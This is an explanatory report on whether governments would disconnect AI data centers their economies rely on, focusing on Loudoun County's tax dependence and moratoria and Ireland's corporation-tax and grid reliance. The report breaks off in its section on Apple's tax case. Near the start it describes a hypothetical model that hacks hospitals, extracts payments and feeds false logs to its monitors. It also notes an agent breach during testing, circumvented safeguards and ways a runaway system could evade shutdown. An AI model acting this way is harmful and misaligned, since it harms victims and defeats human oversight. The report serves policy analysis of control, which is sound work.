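# Would host governments act against AI facilities their economies depend on?

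## What would a government be asked to switch off, and who would decide?

Large AI systems run in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Each data center is in some government's territory. If a system running there began to behave dangerously, that government could in principle cut the building's power or network connection, or order the operator to stop the machines. It would then lose some of the taxes, jobs and growth the data center brings, and some governments also see data centers as an advantage over rival states. It is far from settled whether a government would accept these losses, and what evidence of danger would persuade it to.

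The host government is the local or national government of the territory where a facility stands. The home government is the government of the country where the company that owns or operates the facility is based. Disconnection, whether temporary or permanent, means cutting a running facility off from power or networks, or ordering its operator to stop it.

People most often talk about disconnecting an AI system in response to loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a moderately severe case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the system gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations,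 including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments labeled as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the system feeds it false logs. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted version and cannot turn it off, so somebody else has to decide whether to stop the machines.

### The facilities

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and building permits, counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and contain chips specialized for AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The comparison is rough, since the data center figure measures capacity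 rather than consumption and excludes cooling, and Epoch expects only about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Still, the site's capacity is on the scale of a city's power use. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin of about 2,263 MW for 2028, and the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

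Most data centers are much smaller. Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the largest US markets, puts a typical one at 30 to 200 MW and all those within its borders at 3,000 MW or more, according to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026). A Harvard study covered 403 "hyperscale" data centers across the country, the very large kind that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S* reports that they used about 82 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, or 1.8% of US electricity. The study's lead author told CBS that the number of such sites has more than doubled since. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* adds that Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa accounted for over half of the electricity.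 Not all of it went to AI. Data centers of this kind also handle email, photographs and film streaming, so turning one off could disrupt those services too.

Control of a building can give a government control of an AI system because the system needs hardware to run. A trained model is a very large file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy, but running it is harder. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware is the part of AI that a government can most easily get hold of. Large-scale training and use often need thousands of specialized chips in one place, with a power supply to match, and that is hard to hide. A government can count chips and measure what they are capable of. It can also physically keep people away from them, which it cannot do with an algorithm that is already in circulation.

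This argument works best for training, the process that produces a model. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Switching off some rented racks in a mid-sized building would do very little harm to the host country's economy, far less than losing a site like New Carlisle. But the government would also have less control over the system, because more places could run a copy. Epoch's catalog of 86 sites covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

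### Able, allowed and willing

A government will disconnect a facility only if it is able to, the law allows it, and it is willing. A government can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third, though discussions of an AI "kill switch" tend to treat them as one.

Whether an AI system can be switched off depends partly on engineering. Colgan and colleagues set out six responses in order of escalation: the developer or the firm using the model monitors it; one of them, or the cloud provider, cuts the model's network access and revokes its passwords; the developer shuts the model down; the data center's operator shuts the building down; network carriers are compelled to block the building's connections; and the utility cuts the power. Each can fail. A system may hold login credentials that nobody knows about, or copies may already run on machines that the developer does not control.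 Blocking a building's network requires reaching many private companies, and missing even one connection is a problem. Cutting the power may not work either, since on-site backup generation kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think shutting down a system is technically fairly simple if it sits only in data centers. If it has spread across personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

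Colgan and colleagues say that if the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to cut power to an escaped system, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and lawfully. If the companies refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. Bills before Congress would change this. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee in late November 2026. The bill would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident. It also does not count incidents that occur during structured testing, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent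 had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in an incident that began inside a test.

Willingness is the hardest of the three to observe, and the other two don't determine it. Legislators who badly wanted a shutdown power could presumably create one, so the missing law is evidence of reluctance, but only weak evidence, because legislatures are slow on most issues and this one is new. Colgan and colleagues allow that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. If so, the response to an emergency would depend on whether the government wanted to act and physically could. The law would matter most in moderate cases like the hacking firm, where its absence gives a hesitant government a respectable reason to wait.

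A government's ability to stop a system also affects its willingness to try. If the system can restart on other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, a host that disconnects a facility loses what the facility provides without stopping the system. A government that refuses in those circumstances may have judged the measure useless, so its refusal should not be taken as evidence of economic dependence.

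### The range of actions

"Acting against AI facilities" can mean anything from a zoning decision to the closure of an industry. The table lists the steps from mildest to harshest, using the United States as the example.

| Action | What the host gives up | Who could order it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new facilities | Revenue it does not yet have | County or city; state |
| Put conditions on running facilities | Some goodwill, perhaps some later investment | State; federal government in a grid emergency |
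| Stop one workload for a short time | Little directly; users of that system lose it | The developer; federal government in some cases |
| Disconnect one facility | Tax and services it already relies on, including other customers' work in the same building | The operator; a court, slowly |
| Close many facilities | A part of the economy | Nobody, quickly and within existing law |

Nearly all the visible activity is in the top row. By September 2026, 26 US states had passed or were considering moratoriums and other limits on data centers, according to IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*. A moratorium temporarily stops the approval or connection of new facilities and usually doesn't affect those already running. The details of these measures don't show that governments will stand up to the industry when they have to.

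Orange County in Florida adopted a 12-month moratorium on December 1, 2026. Central Florida Public Media's *How an Orange County commissioner ended up voting against her own data* (2026) lists the concerns of its sponsor, Kelly Martinez Semrad: electricity bills, groundwater, noise and pollution. None of these concerns what an AI system might do. A county planner told the commissioners that the aim was to write proper land-use rules, not to impose a ban. Martinez Semrad wanted to remove a clause that lets the commission waive the ordinance, because Florida voters had just approved a cut in homeowners' property tax and she expected counties short of cash to look for quick money. A moratorium is the mildest step, since the county gives up only income it has never had, but its sponsor still worried that commissioners would put revenue first.

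Disconnecting a running facility is a different decision from delaying a new one. The government has already budgeted for the facility's tax revenue, and a shutdown harms many more people than the developer whose application is delayed. A data center can run many jobs for many customers at once, so cutting it off to stop one system stops the rest too. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses could lose working processes overnight if even a single model became unavailable. Officials facing a runaway system might also have only hours to act, whereas Martinez Semrad pursued her moratorium for months.

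Conversely, a government that welcomes every new data center might still cut one off in an emergency, because it would be acting for a different reason. Its enthusiasm for building reflects its view of taxes and growth, and is weak evidence of how much danger it would tolerate.

The best example from the middle of the table is the US government's decision on June 12, 2026 to put export controls on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. It had issued the order in response to a report that researchers at Amazon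 had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge, says that weaker models could do the same.

The government made this decision quickly, because of a perceived danger, against a leading American company, and on evidence the company thought thin. That makes it stronger evidence than any moratorium that a government will act against AI it considers dangerous. But the government gave up little. No building lost power, the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and only one company and its customers bore the loss, for less than three weeks. The case shows that Washington will stop a product, but it could require much stronger evidence before disconnecting a campus.

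### The levels of government

Several governments can have a say over one building. A county or city controls what companies build on its land, and often taxes it. A state or province writes wider rules and sometimes considers emergency powers of its own. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a panel to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, about two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). The national host government has most of the emergency authority. The company's home government has power over the company wherever the building is.

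Suppose an American company runs a data center in Loudoun County, which collects the local tax. In November 2026, the county paused decisions on some new data center applications. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued against the pause and put the tax revenue at about $1.3 billion for 2026, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*. The group has an interest in the outcome, but nobody doubts that the sum is large.

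The closest thing to a working model for an emergency is what happens when the electricity grid runs short. PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C. and 13 states, including Virginia, has asked the federal government for help several times in 2026. In January the Secretary of Energy authorized it to make data centers and other large customers run their backup generators, as a last resort before or during the most severe grade of grid alert. The order took effect immediately and lasted five days, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM got similar permission during a heat wave in May, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, which names Maryland and Virginia as the areas under most strain. PJM applied again in late June, and the resulting order from the Department of Energy (2026) lets it call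 on local utilities to carry out the order.

The chain of command therefore runs from the Secretary of Energy to PJM to the utilities and the generators behind the data center. Loudoun's board of supervisors is not part of it. Federal officials can evidently give orders to running data centers at short notice, but these orders were meant to reduce strain on the grid, and a data center that switches to its own generators keeps computing.

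It is less clear who would decide to switch off a dangerous AI system in the same building, but it would not be the county either. The company would have the first chance to act. After that, the decision would fall to a court, or to Homeland Security if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act. More than one company may be involved. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user, so one firm controls the building and another controls the model. The people in Loudoun with the most tax at stake would have little say. The officials who did decide would not have to balance the county's budget, but they would be concerned about national growth and competition with other countries, and they would hear from Loudoun's representatives.

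Control would be more divided if the building were in Dublin instead of Virginia, where the national host is also the company's home government. Irish authorities would control the site and its grid connection, while the United States would still have authority over the company. A Dublin facility that was serving Fable 5 on June 12 would have stopped serving it that day without any decision by an Irish official. But if Ireland ordered the building disconnected, the company would still be free to run the same model from another country.

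## How far does Loudoun County depend on data centers?

Loudoun County would have little say in a disconnection, but it would be the first government to lose revenue. The county is a suburb of Washington with about 440,000 people and some 200 data centers, which take up about 3% of its land, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute.

The county charges a real property tax on a data center's building and a personal property tax on the equipment inside. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate* gives the rates as $0.805 per $100 of assessed value for real property and $4.15 per $100 for equipment. At those rates, a building assessed at $100 million brings in $805,000 a year, and servers assessed at the same amount bring in $4.15 million.

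The county expects nearly $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers in fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026. City Journal reports that the budget includes $417 million from the buildings and $879 million from the equipment. At current tax rates, those sums imply about $52 billion of buildings and $21 billion of equipment, so the equipment produces about twice the revenue on less than half the value.

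### A share of what?

Data centers pay 45% of Loudoun County's local tax revenue, which is the best single measure of the county's dependence on them. City Journal gives that figure, out of a total of nearly $2.9 billion. *FY 2027 Budget*, a summary by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, also gives 45%.

Most of the other published percentages measure something else. The 38% figure is a share of general fund revenue in the fiscal 2026 budget. Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, used it that way in a slide presentation, *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025). The county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, did the same, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The general fund is the county's main operating account and includes money other than local taxes, so the percentage is lower.

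The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* that the $1.3 billion is 40% of all revenue. But $1.3 billion is only 24% of the whole $5.4 billion budget, so the 40% is probably also a share of the general fund. The "nearly half" in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Center Alley has lessons to teach. Is metro Atlanta listening?* (2025) is a share of property taxes. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium* attributes the highest claim, "more than half of the county's budget", to local leaders, but none of the budget figures supports it.

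Even at the lower percentages, Loudoun would struggle without the industry. City Journal notes that data centers bring in more revenue than the county spends on everything outside its schools, including police, courts, fire and rescue, libraries and parks. The county estimates that it spends about 4 cents serving data centers for each dollar they pay, compared with 25 cents for typical commercial property. Rizer credits them with helping the county cut its real property tax rate from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805.

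Replacing this $1.3 billion in revenue through the real property tax would nearly double the rate. One cent on the rate raised about $17.3 million in the proposed fiscal 2026 budget, so the county would need about 75 more cents. That would add almost $6,000 to the average homeowner's yearly bill of about $6,280. The true increase would be larger, because the data centers pay part of what each cent raises.

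But nobody is likely to disconnect every data center in Loudoun because of one AI system. If 200 facilities paid equal shares of the $1.3 billion, each would pay about $6.5 million, or half a percent of the total. A building full of new AI chips would pay far more, but the county could still absorb losing one.

### Revenue that needs constant investment

Servers lose value much faster than buildings. If the assessed value of $100 million of servers fell by half, the yearly tax would drop from $4.15 million to about $2.1 million, even if the servers were still doing the same work. Operators have to keep buying replacements for the revenue to stay steady.

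City Journal reports that Loudoun County's revenue from existing data centers keeps rising because operators upgrade to costlier chips. The county's personal property revenue, much of it from data centers, rose from $60 million in fiscal 2013 to over $800 million in fiscal 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* (2025).

Growth like this is hard to forecast. For fiscal 2018 the county budgeted $154.9 million from computer equipment and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019). Revenue was 26% above budget. A shortfall of the same percentage on current equipment revenue would cost the county about $230 million.

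The county's elected board of supervisors set up a revenue stabilization fund in 2023 for this reason, with a target of 10% of a year's data center taxes. The fund held $80 million through fiscal 2025, and Hemstreet's proposal for fiscal 2026 would have added $47.7 million, enough to exceed the target at the time. The county also has general reserves, which the Atlanta Journal-Constitution put at about $1.4 billion, roughly a year of data center revenue. Some of the reserves presumably have other uses.

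Loudoun's officials seem well aware of the danger. The Loudoun Coalition describes a new fiscal strategy that aims to stop the county's dependence on data centers from rising and return to growth led by homeowners' taxes. It says the supervisors, who backed the fiscal 2027 budget unanimously, recognize that the building boom will end. Part of the strategy is to spend surplus data center money on construction that the county would otherwise borrow for. Local taxes now cover $1.25 billion of the six-year capital program, up from $903 million two years earlier.

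This is a sensible way to limit dependence, because a county can postpone a road more easily than it can cut teachers' pay. But the operating budget is growing too, with $105 million more for schools in fiscal 2027 and $28.5 million for pay and benefits. Data centers supplied 69% of that year's increase in tax revenue, so the county relies on them even more for budget growth than for existing services.

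### The cost of 30 days

If the county's data center revenue stopped while the machines were off, Loudoun would lose about $3.6 million a day, based on revenue of $1.3 billion a year. Disconnecting every data center for 30 days would cost the county about $107 million, or 8% of the year's data center revenue. The stabilization fund, at the level Hemstreet proposed, could cover the full loss.

Even this probably overstates the immediate loss. The county taxes the assessed value of buildings and equipment, not the computing they do or the income they earn. A server switched off for a month is still in the building and worth about as much as before. Unless the owner removed it or won a lower assessment, the tax bill would stay the same. A short disconnection might therefore cost the county almost nothing at first, although the operators and their customers could lose a great deal.

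The county would lose money later if the operators stopped investing. A company that thought another shutdown was likely might install its next servers elsewhere and let the old ones in Loudoun lose value. If the assessed value of the equipment fell by half, the county would lose about $440 million a year, or 15% of its tax revenue, even if no buildings closed. The stabilization fund could cover that loss for less than four months.

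How likely companies would be to leave Loudoun after a shutdown would depend on who ordered it and why. A company could escape the risk of another county order by moving to the next county, but a federal order could reach it anywhere in the United States. Companies might also treat the shutdown of one runaway system as a rare accident. A supervisor worried about the budget would therefore have much more reason to fear a policy of repeated shutdowns than a single emergency.

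### From automatic approval to a pause

For 25 years Loudoun made it unusually easy to build a data center. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator ruled that data centers counted as offices. The ruling allowed by-right development in commercial zones. Planning staff had to approve any project that met the written rules, without a vote by the supervisors. Rizer told City Journal that speed and certainty were the county's main advantage.

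The supervisors ended by-right use for data centers on March 18, 2025, by a vote of 7 to 2. New data centers now need a special exception, with public hearings before the Planning Commission and the supervisors, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*. The board exempted many projects whose developers had applied before February 12 of that year.

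Two supervisors, Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony, later tried to apply the new rules to 23 of the exempted projects, none of which had been built yet. On September 1, 2026, the board postponed the vote and asked the county attorney to review the proposal because members wanted to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

Briskman had meanwhile proposed a wider pause. Residents had "basically been begging us to do something", she said in States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). On July 22 the board voted 6 to 1 to have staff study a pause. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that County Attorney Leo Rogers warned that Virginia law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances. At that stage the proposed pause covered even site plans,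 according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026).

In October, before the final vote, Amazon dropped its plan to build data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, the center of the county's data center industry. Residents and elected officials had been fighting the project (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Their resistance showed that political opposition in the county could make even one of the world's largest companies abandon a site, but it did not affect the data centers Amazon has had in Loudoun since 2006.

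The supervisors approved the pause on November 17, 2026, by seven votes to one. ServerNews, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, also reports one abstention. Some reports give the length of the pause as 10 months and others as 12, probably because the 12 months began retroactively on September 15, according to ServerNews, which left about 10 from the date of the vote.

Reports also disagree on what the county has stopped. ServerNews says that it no longer accepts applications. Business News This Week, which has the fullest account of the county's announcement, says that developers can still apply, staff reviews and Planning Commission hearings can continue, and the supervisors will generally defer only their own final hearings and votes. *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (Cornfield, 2026) also describes a delay in approvals. A delay in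 approvals is more likely to be right than a stop to applications, since it matches the county's announcement.

The pause could affect 33 active applications, but only 20 of them include a data center. The others are for electrical substations. The supervisors can make exceptions for projects that keep the grid reliable and for applications close to a legal deadline for a decision. Two exemptions are much larger:

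- Applications that staff decide without a vote are outside the pause.
- So is all property in the Route 28 Tax District, where commercial owners pay a small extra tax for roads. In return the county guaranteed them that it wouldn't reduce their building rights.

According to City Journal, much of the county's main data center cluster is inside that district. The plan became much narrower between July and November.

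### Who wanted it, and who did not

Residents complain about noise, power lines, and buildings too close to homes. One of them, Greg Pirio, lives 200 yards from a data center in Sterling (Murph 2026, *Data Center Boom*). Phyllis Randall, who chairs the board, says that data center companies have outbid developers who wanted to build affordable housing. She used to win people over by explaining what the industry did for their tax rate, but she says in Data Center Frontier's 2025 article that they now answer, "I will pay more taxes. Stop building them."

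That answer is hard to judge, because residents can give it safely while the county keeps their tax rate low, and few are probably thinking of a 75-cent increase. Residents' opinions also differ. City Journal describes a group of homeowners surrounded by data centers who asked the county to rezone their land so they could sell it for more.

More than 1,000 members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the electricians' union, feared they would lose work if the county paused new data center applications, according to FOX 5 DC's report on the September vote. Union official Don Slaiman has described the jobs as six-figure blue-collar work. In FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County board approves 10-month pause on new data center applications*, the Data Center Coalition put the number of jobs at 17,000 and warned that disrupting approvals would probably lead to lawsuits.

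The union's position doesn't tell us much about how it would respond to a disconnection, because its members earn their money largely from construction. By one estimate, an average completed data center has only about 50 employees, so turning one off for a month would threaten few local jobs. A long moratorium would hurt electricians more than a short disconnection would, even though the disconnection is harsher for the operator.

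### The county next door and the state

Prince William County, which borders Loudoun, has gone further in some respects. It had 44 completed data center buildings at the start of 2024, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). In July 2026 its supervisors rejected Dulles Cloud South, a plan for about 2,000 acres that would have been among the largest data center projects in the world. The vote was unanimous, according to the Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's *Rep. Subramanyam Statement on PWC Board of Supervisors’ Vote* (2026). Kraft's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reports that members wanted to keep to the county's land-use plan and avoid "piecemeal development". In September the board voted unanimously to end automatic approvals, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end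 automatic data center approvals*.

Prince William also raised taxes on its existing data centers. It increased the rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100 to shift more of the burden from residents, according to the Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a page by the supervisor who proposed the change. Loudoun kept its rate at $4.15. An 8% increase is far milder than cutting the power, but it imposed a cost on facilities that could have responded by investing elsewhere. Because the county stood to gain revenue, the increase shows a willingness to risk some investment for money, but not a willingness to give up money for safety.

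Virginia's state government has exempted data center operators from sales tax on the servers they buy since 2010, a policy it adopted after losing a project to North Carolina. The exemption cost about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. The committee backs the state Senate's budget, which would end the exemption. The $1.6 billion is more than Loudoun collects from the industry in total, but it probably overstates what repeal would bring in, because companies would buy some of those servers for use in other states.

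State legislators and the county disagree over the exemption. During a dispute over the state budget, Rizer defended the industry, and state senator Creigh Deeds replied, "What do you expect someone from Loudoun County to say?" SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* reports that Deeds also said localities that want data centers would have to provide the incentives themselves. The exemption reduces the state's sales tax revenue, while the data centers help fund Loudoun's schools. On revenue alone, a legislator from elsewhere in Virginia therefore has less reason than a Loudoun supervisor to protect the data centers.

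The state isn't eager to stop building, however. In November 2026, environmental groups asked Governor Abigail Spanberger to support a statewide pause until new rules are in force. She doesn't favor one, though Democrats have submitted a bill for the 2027 session and Republicans have promised another (Kutner, 2026, *Virginia environmental groups ask for data center pause*). According to City Journal, data centers accounted for over 80% of new corporate investment in Virginia from 2022 to 2024.

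### What the county has actually risked

Like other moratoria, Loudoun's pause gave up only future income, and probably little of it. Rizer counted 53 million square feet of finished data centers and another 44 million under development, and the pause exempts much of the work already under way. The county's data center revenue could keep rising even if the supervisors refused to vote on new projects for the whole year, so the pause is weak evidence of how they would treat facilities that are already running.

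The pause is evidence that a county this dependent on data centers will not always do what the industry wants. The supervisors acted because enough voters asked them to, despite objections from the companies that pay 45% of the county's taxes and from a union with many local members. If residents feared an AI system as much as they dislike substations, the tax revenue alone would probably not stop the board from acting.

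The dispute over the 23 exempted projects is better evidence of how the county would treat running facilities, because the developers already held rights that the county would have had to take away. The supervisors had voted by a wide margin to end by-right approval for future projects, but they paused to get legal advice on a proposal to withdraw it from projects that already had it. The owner of a running data center would have more reason to sue, with a building, equipment and customers to protect as well as a permit.

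## Has dependence on technology companies made Ireland reluctant to act against them?

Loudoun County taxes data centers' buildings and servers, but most of the revenue Ireland gets from technology companies comes from taxing their profits. A company can report profits in Ireland whether or not it runs a data center there. An Irish government deciding whether to disconnect a facility would therefore worry less about losing the facility than about how its owner might react.

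### What the companies pay and what the buildings pay

Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, excluding one-off money from a court ruling against Apple. That was almost a third of all tax revenue, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), an annual report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. With the Apple money, the total was €34.7 billion. Ten corporate groups paid 59% of the €32.9 billion, and foreign-owned multinationals as a whole paid 87%.

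The report doesn't name the taxpayers, so outsiders have to estimate who they are. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) estimates that the three largest groups paid 46% of the total in 2024, and that two technology groups alone paid almost €11 billion, or nearly 40%. Cronin is an economist at the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog. He calls these estimates much cruder than he would like, because the companies don't publish figures for each subsidiary. In December 2026 the council put the top three's share for 2025 at about 43%. The Journal's *It wouldn’t take much to wobble the country’s finances right now* takes the three to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly.

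The Department of Finance estimates that €18.8 billion of the 2026 receipts is "excess", meaning that domestic activity doesn't account for it. Without the excess, the government would run a deficit of almost €11 billion this year and about €20 billion by 2030. According to The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026), the council warned that if a mild downturn cost the state half the excess while spending kept growing, the national debt could be put on an unsustainable path. Half the excess is about €9.4 billion, less than the two technology groups paid in 2024.

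The data centers themselves bring in much less. The government commissioned the consultancy KPMG to measure their value. According to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, building and running data centers added €2.2 billion to the economy in 2024 and accounted for 19,500 jobs and €280 million in employment-related tax. That tax is about 0.3% of Ireland's total tax revenue, whereas data centers pay 45% of Loudoun's local taxes. The €280 million leaves out corporation tax and the rates that businesses pay to local councils, which makes the comparison a little unfair to Ireland's data centers. But even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be small compared with the tax the companies pay on their profits.

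The job figures need similar care. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said in January 2026 that data centers directly employed 21,000 people, according to The Irish Times' *New plan for large energy users envisages almost €19bn investment* (2026). KPMG's *The Value of Data Centres to Ireland* gives a similar number, more than 20,000, but it includes jobs in all of the foreign data center operators' activities in Ireland, even those unrelated to the data centers. Burke later told the public broadcaster RTÉ that 60% of data center employment is in construction. If that split applies to KPMG's 19,500, only about 7,800 people work at running sites. The government may not have had better numbers, because the enterprise department told parliament in 2021 that it did not collect employment figures for each data center, according to the Oireachtas (2021) record.

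KPMG also says that data centers "underpin" 876,000 jobs, or 32% of national employment, across six sectors that rely on them. Most of those people would keep their jobs if one data center closed, and many of their employers could use one in another country. The number is more useful as a rough guide to how many people's work might be briefly disrupted if the government disconnected many sites at once without warning.

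A company's tax payments are only loosely tied to its data centers. Apple abandoned a proposed data center in County Galway in 2018, after years of planning delays, and is still thought to be one of Ireland's three largest taxpayers. The government would probably lose almost no tax directly if it cut off one facility for a month, but it would lose a great deal if Apple or Microsoft responded by booking profits elsewhere. Cronin, who doesn't discuss shutdowns, considers the largest taxpayers well established in Ireland but says that changes in American tax and trade policy could make a big difference to where they locate.

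### A quarter of the electricity

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Households used 28%. Data centers accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in consumption over the decade. These percentages are approximate because the CSO's source data doesn't list data centers separately, so it has to identify them partly by searching for operators' names.

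Data centers give the government a reason to resist the industry, because the electricity they use is unavailable to others. By 2021 the grid was short of capacity. That November the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. According to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, its criteria were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium in practice.

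The stop mattered most in Dublin, where the grid was under the greatest strain. Dublin is Europe's second-largest data center market, with about 1,150 MW in operation in mid-2025, according to Mondaq's *Ireland’s Data Centre Connections*. But existing sites kept growing, and data centers' electricity consumption rose 91%, from 4,012 gigawatt-hours in 2021 to 7,663 in 2025, presumably because operators were still filling capacity they had contracted earlier. The regulator had denied companies new connections but left existing ones in place, and Loudoun's supervisors later did the same with planning permission.

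The CRU ended the effective moratorium on December 12, 2025. Its new policy, which CRU summarizes on its website, sets three main conditions for a new data center:

- It must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the most power it may draw from the grid, and must offer that power to the wholesale market.
- It must meet at least 80% of its yearly demand from new renewable projects in Ireland, though it has six years to get there.
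- The grid operators must consider whether the local network has room for it.

The first condition could make a data center harder to switch off. According to Mondaq, a site drawing between 1 and 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) may put its generators behind its own meter, so it could keep running if it lost its grid connection. Larger sites, which include almost all the hyperscale ones, must connect their generators to the grid separately, which gives the grid operator more control. But in January 2026 Burke also promised a law on "private wires", which would let large users build their own networks and bypass the national grid. The government wants these measures to relieve the grid, but each would reduce a utility's control over data centers.

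### The argument over building more

The January announcement was part of a plan to attract large energy users, mainly data centers. The plan encourages them to build in "green energy parks" next to renewable power. Ministers hope for €18.9 billion of public and private investment in the electricity network. The government expects very little room for new connections in Dublin, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's Policy Pivot On Data Centre Delivery*, but opposition politicians accused it of lifting the ban there. Jennifer Whitmore of the Social Democrats said renewable power should go to residents and small businesses first, and Labour's Ciarán Ahern said families were subsidizing the industry, according to ITPro's *Irish data center expansion plans draw fire*.

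Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, wanted a guarantee that households would not pay for the energy parks. A report it commissioned claimed that data centers were already adding about €90 a year to a household's electricity bill by driving up wholesale prices. A UN report called Ireland a "cautionary tale". Darragh O'Brien, the energy minister, answered that the government was managing the industry's electricity use appropriately, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres’ energy use being ‘managed appropriately’ by Government, Darragh O’Brien says* (2026).

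The industry argued that the limits were deterring investors. Its lobby group, Digital Infrastructure Ireland, launched a study that described the limits as a considerable risk to foreign investment and data centers as critical to the country's corporate tax windfall, according to Irish Tech News' *ICT sector contributes €107.5 billion to the economy*. KPMG warned in a report for the government that limiting development could lead to the loss of up to 94,000 jobs and €1.6 billion a year in employment-related tax by 2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'*.

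The KPMG warning is the best evidence in this dispute that dependence affects policy. The department paid for a report on the industry's value, and ministers used it to defend expansion. But the claim that 94,000 jobs depend on further building is a forecast about investors' confidence, which a single emergency shutdown might not damage much.

Pressure on the grid is getting worse. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee heard that data centers could use about 35% of Ireland's electricity by 2035, and that new ones designed for AI need more power than 100,000 homes, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

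### Apple's €13 billion

Critics who say that Ireland protects technology companies usually start with Apple, because the government fought in court against an order to collect back taxes from the company. The European Commission, which enforces EU limits on state aid (government help for particular companies), decided in August 2016 that two Irish tax rulings had given Apple an illegal advantage. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest, which was more than the country then collected in corporation tax in a year.

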